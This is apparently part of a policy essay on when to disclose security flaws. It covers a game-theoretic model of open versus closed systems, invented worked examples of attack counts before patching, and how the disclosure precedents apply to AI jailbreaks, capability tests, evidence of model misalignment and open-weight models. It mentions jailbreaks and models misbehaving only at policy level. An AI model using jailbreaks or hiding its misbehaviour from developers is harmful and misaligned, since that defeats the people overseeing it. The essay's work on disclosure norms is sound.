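In an invented example, two equally skilled hackers each choose between one open and one closed system, and each hacker has a 20% chance of being bad. A flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 4 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 2. Suppose bad hackers choose the closed system and good ones the open system. Because most hackers are good, the closed system is less crowded, and a hacker there gets the flaw 90% of the time, against 60% in the open one. The extra 30 percentage points are worth 3 to a bad hacker, which is more than the cost, but only 1.2 to a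 good one. Neither type gains by switching, so only bad hackers find flaws in the closed system.

Park and Park proved a similar result for many hackers with different skills and motives, and for many systems of different value. If there are enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to be first. They calculated how many hackers would be enough under 54 combinations of assumptions, assuming that one hacker in five was bad. An average of 107 or fewer was enough in 49 of the combinations. The most demanding combination required up to 4,303 because its good hackers were almost as strongly motivated as its bad ones.

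The result depends on the cost of examining a closed system. If it rises from 2 to 6 in the small example, both hackers choose the open system, where a bad hacker then wins 20% of the time, and nobody attacks the closed one. This exception disappears in the larger models because Park and Park assume that a few hackers are motivated enough to accept any cost, or at least a high one. A nuclear plant probably fits the exception better than a voting machine.

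Park and Park also assume that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay a little, the proof for very large numbers of hackers may fail, though they expect the result to hold for realistic numbers.

Their model ends when someone finds the flaw, so a good hacker's discovery counts as a success even if owners take ten years to install the patch. The model also compares systems that are easy to examine with ones that are hard to examine, rather than comparing what happens when a known flaw is published or concealed. It therefore supports Switzerland's decision to publish its voting code more than Project Basecamp's decision to publish attack tools.

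Park and Park suggest that AI tools will increase the number of hackers and may make attacks more profitable, which would strengthen their result. But AI could also make closed systems cheaper to examine. In the model, the difference between open and closed systems disappears as the cost of examining closed systems approaches zero.

### Counting attacks before the patch arrives

To decide whether to publish a known flaw, one has to count the attacks that happen while owners are patching. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program and another 1,000 use an industrial controller. Each product has one flaw, and a patch exists. All the numbers here are invented:

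- While the flaw is secret, nobody installs the patch, and attackers hit one in 1,000 unpatched installations a month.
- Once the maker publishes the flaw and the patch, they hit one in 200 a month.
- After publication, 90% of the program's users patch at a steady pace within 30 days, and the rest never do.
- Controller owners patch at their annual shutdowns, which fall evenly through the year.

The program has an average of 550 unpatched installations in the first month after publication and 100 in each of the next 11, a total of 1,650 installation-months. The controllers average 500 all year, or 6,000 installation-months. Under secrecy, each product has 12,000. Multiplying by the attack rates gives the expected attacks in the first year:

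| Product | Flaw kept secret | Flaw and patch published | Owners warned privately, with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Controller | 12 | 30 | 6 |

Publishing the flaw reduces attacks on the program but increases attacks on the controller. Publication would also reduce attacks on the controller if attackers were better at finding the flaw on their own. If they hit three in 1,000 installations a month without publication, secrecy leads to 36 attacks, while publication still leads to 30. The totals are equal at a rate of 2.5 in 1,000 a month.

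Counting more years can also change whether publication or secrecy is better. After publication, all the controllers are patched after a year, but secrecy leads to another 12 attacks every year, so publication is better by the third year. If the controller has no patch, publication leads to 60 attacks a year for as long as the controllers stay in use, unless owners can protect them some other way.

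The private warning looks best in both rows because the example assumes that none of the 1,000 recipients leaks it. This assumption is optimistic, though it is more realistic for a few large operators than for every user of a popular program.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) offers some evidence about the real rates. It compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws given only limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. The researchers added in an article for LSE that disclosure may help defenders less when they are already overburdened, as many software maintainers now are.

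Other evidence suggests that secrecy protects less than it used to. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimated that exploitation now begins seven days before the patch on average. In 2018, the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most published flaws in industrial equipment seem never to be exploited. The averages show that some attackers exploit flaws before a patch is released, but not how likely attackers are to find a particular flaw.

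### Choices that recur

People in most of the cases had to decide whether they could publish the lesson without the method. When Swire's article appeared, David Byrden objected that supporters of disclosure do not want to publish everything. Farber (2004) forwarded his message to a mailing list in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. Schneider could have reminded customers to turn a key without describing Triton. But sometimes publishing the lesson also reveals the method, as nobody could have told the public that flights from Las Vegas had lost their marshals without also telling hijackers.

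AI is making this separation harder for software. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw suspicious probes of a website within about ten minutes of sharing a fix for discussion. He also found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the problem, according to *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). This is one maintainer's experience, and a probe is not a successful attack, but a vague public notice may no longer give owners much time.

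Whoever finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell first. The best recipient is whoever can reduce the danger soonest, which may not be the maker. Sprint, for example, protected the Jeeps before most owners had updated their software. In several cases the first recipient did not pass the warning on. Volkswagen, for example, learned of the flaw in its car keys half a year after the maker of the chips did. A finder should ask the first recipient who else needs the warning, and check that they got it.

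Deadlines work better when the organisation that would be embarrassed does not control them. Separate deadlines for the warning and the repair also help, such as the FDA's 30 days for the first and 60 for the second. A single deadline tends to delay the warning until the repair is ready, or to make the details public before then.

An independent reader with full access can check whether the secret part contains what its owner claims. Such a check is useful because, according to Swire's draft, companies with market power and government agencies both tend to hide more than is good for society. In a later article, described in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he treated the wish to beat competitors as a separate motive for secrecy. Only a reader who sees the secret passage can tell whether it was withheld for security or for competitive advantage.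 The reader must also be able to publish a judgement and send the findings to whoever can act on them, which the seal on the Georgia report long prevented.

### Matching AI information to older rules

Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. Because the definitions don't distinguish two kinds of flaw, a developer has to choose a disclosure rule based on what a reader could do with the information.

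**Incidents and near misses.** Air accident reports are the closest precedent for reporting AI incidents, and NASA's confidential reports are the closest for near misses. But a plane crash is hard to hide, while an AI agent's actions are often recorded only in the developer's logs. Removing names from reports also protects pilots better than developers, because so few companies train the most capable models that a developer is easier to identify. Most facts about an incident give attackers little help, which favours publishing them under the company's name. However, a company that expects lawsuits may investigate less. A more closed scheme would send the full report to a regulator and publish only the lesson.

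Coordinated disclosure suits jailbreaks of models that run on the developer's own servers, but imperfectly, because similar jailbreaks usually remain after each fix and it can be unclear whom to tell. Hall and colleagues ask whether a researcher who finds that a model reveals private text from its training data should inform the developer, the data's owner or the people the data describes. The interests of these three parties may conflict. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations.

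Park and Park's model supports more openness about jailbreaks. A confidentiality agreement makes research harder for people who report jailbreaks, but not for criminals, who do not sign one. A developer could reply that one jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon might do more harm than a thousand ordinary ones. That would justify keeping such jailbreaks private for longer, but not permanently concealing that they exist.

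**Capability results.** A test of how much a model could help an attacker resembles a chemical plant's worst-case analysis, because both estimate possible harm but not its likelihood. However, the plant endangers people within a certain radius, who know they live near it, while a model could help someone attack people anywhere. Hall and colleagues discuss a comparison with biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are also hard to fix.

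Publishing the results gives hospitals, software maintainers and governments time to prepare. A more cautious developer could announce only the level of danger and give the detailed results to those building defences. The test itself needs some secrecy because it becomes less useful when its details are public. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and know of no good parallel for this in security research.

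The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse is closely comparable to evidence of misalignment in an AI model. Other plants had the same kind of reactor and could have used the warning before Three Mile Island, just as developers who train models in similar ways could check for the same behaviour. But the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox understood what the operators had done wrong, while a developer may not know why its model misbehaved.

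Developers could publish nearly all of this evidence except the exact tests. The best argument for a closed group is that the developer that searches hardest for bad behaviour will find the most and may look the least safe. Developers might search more thoroughly if they first compared results in private, as nuclear operators do through INPO. The public would then need another way to learn of problems the group did not fix.

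Redacted nuclear safety documents are the closest precedent for AI safety cases, but nuclear inspectors read the full version and can refuse a licence. Nuclear engineers also have decades of records on pumps and valves, and the plant they describe will run for decades more. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a reviewer has to check whether the old argument still applies. The developer can publish the argument in full except for marked deletions, which lets outsiders find weak assumptions. If the argument would reveal how to defeat the safeguards, the developer can give the full text to reviewers and publish their count of unresolved problems.

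### Flaws without a patch and released models

Swire warned in a draft that once defenders have fixed everything they can, disclosing a remaining flaw may show attackers how to exploit it without improving the defence. Among these cases, old industrial controllers are the closest precedent. Their owners wanted protection and could at least isolate the controllers from other networks.

That similarity doesn't hold for a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. A criminal can test jailbreaks on his own copy as often as he likes without the developer noticing, so withholding one method may delay him only briefly. Patching reduced the number of targets in the worked example, but here attackers would have to install the patch on their own copies, which they have no reason to do.

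Advocates of disclosing a weakness in such a model can argue that it helps other developers avoid the same weakness before releasing their own weights, and that banks and hospitals need to know what criminals can already do. Those who prefer secrecy can reply that many criminals would not find the method themselves. A developer could address much of both arguments by publishing the weakness and its severity, but sharing the working method only with people who are building defences or preparing a similar release.
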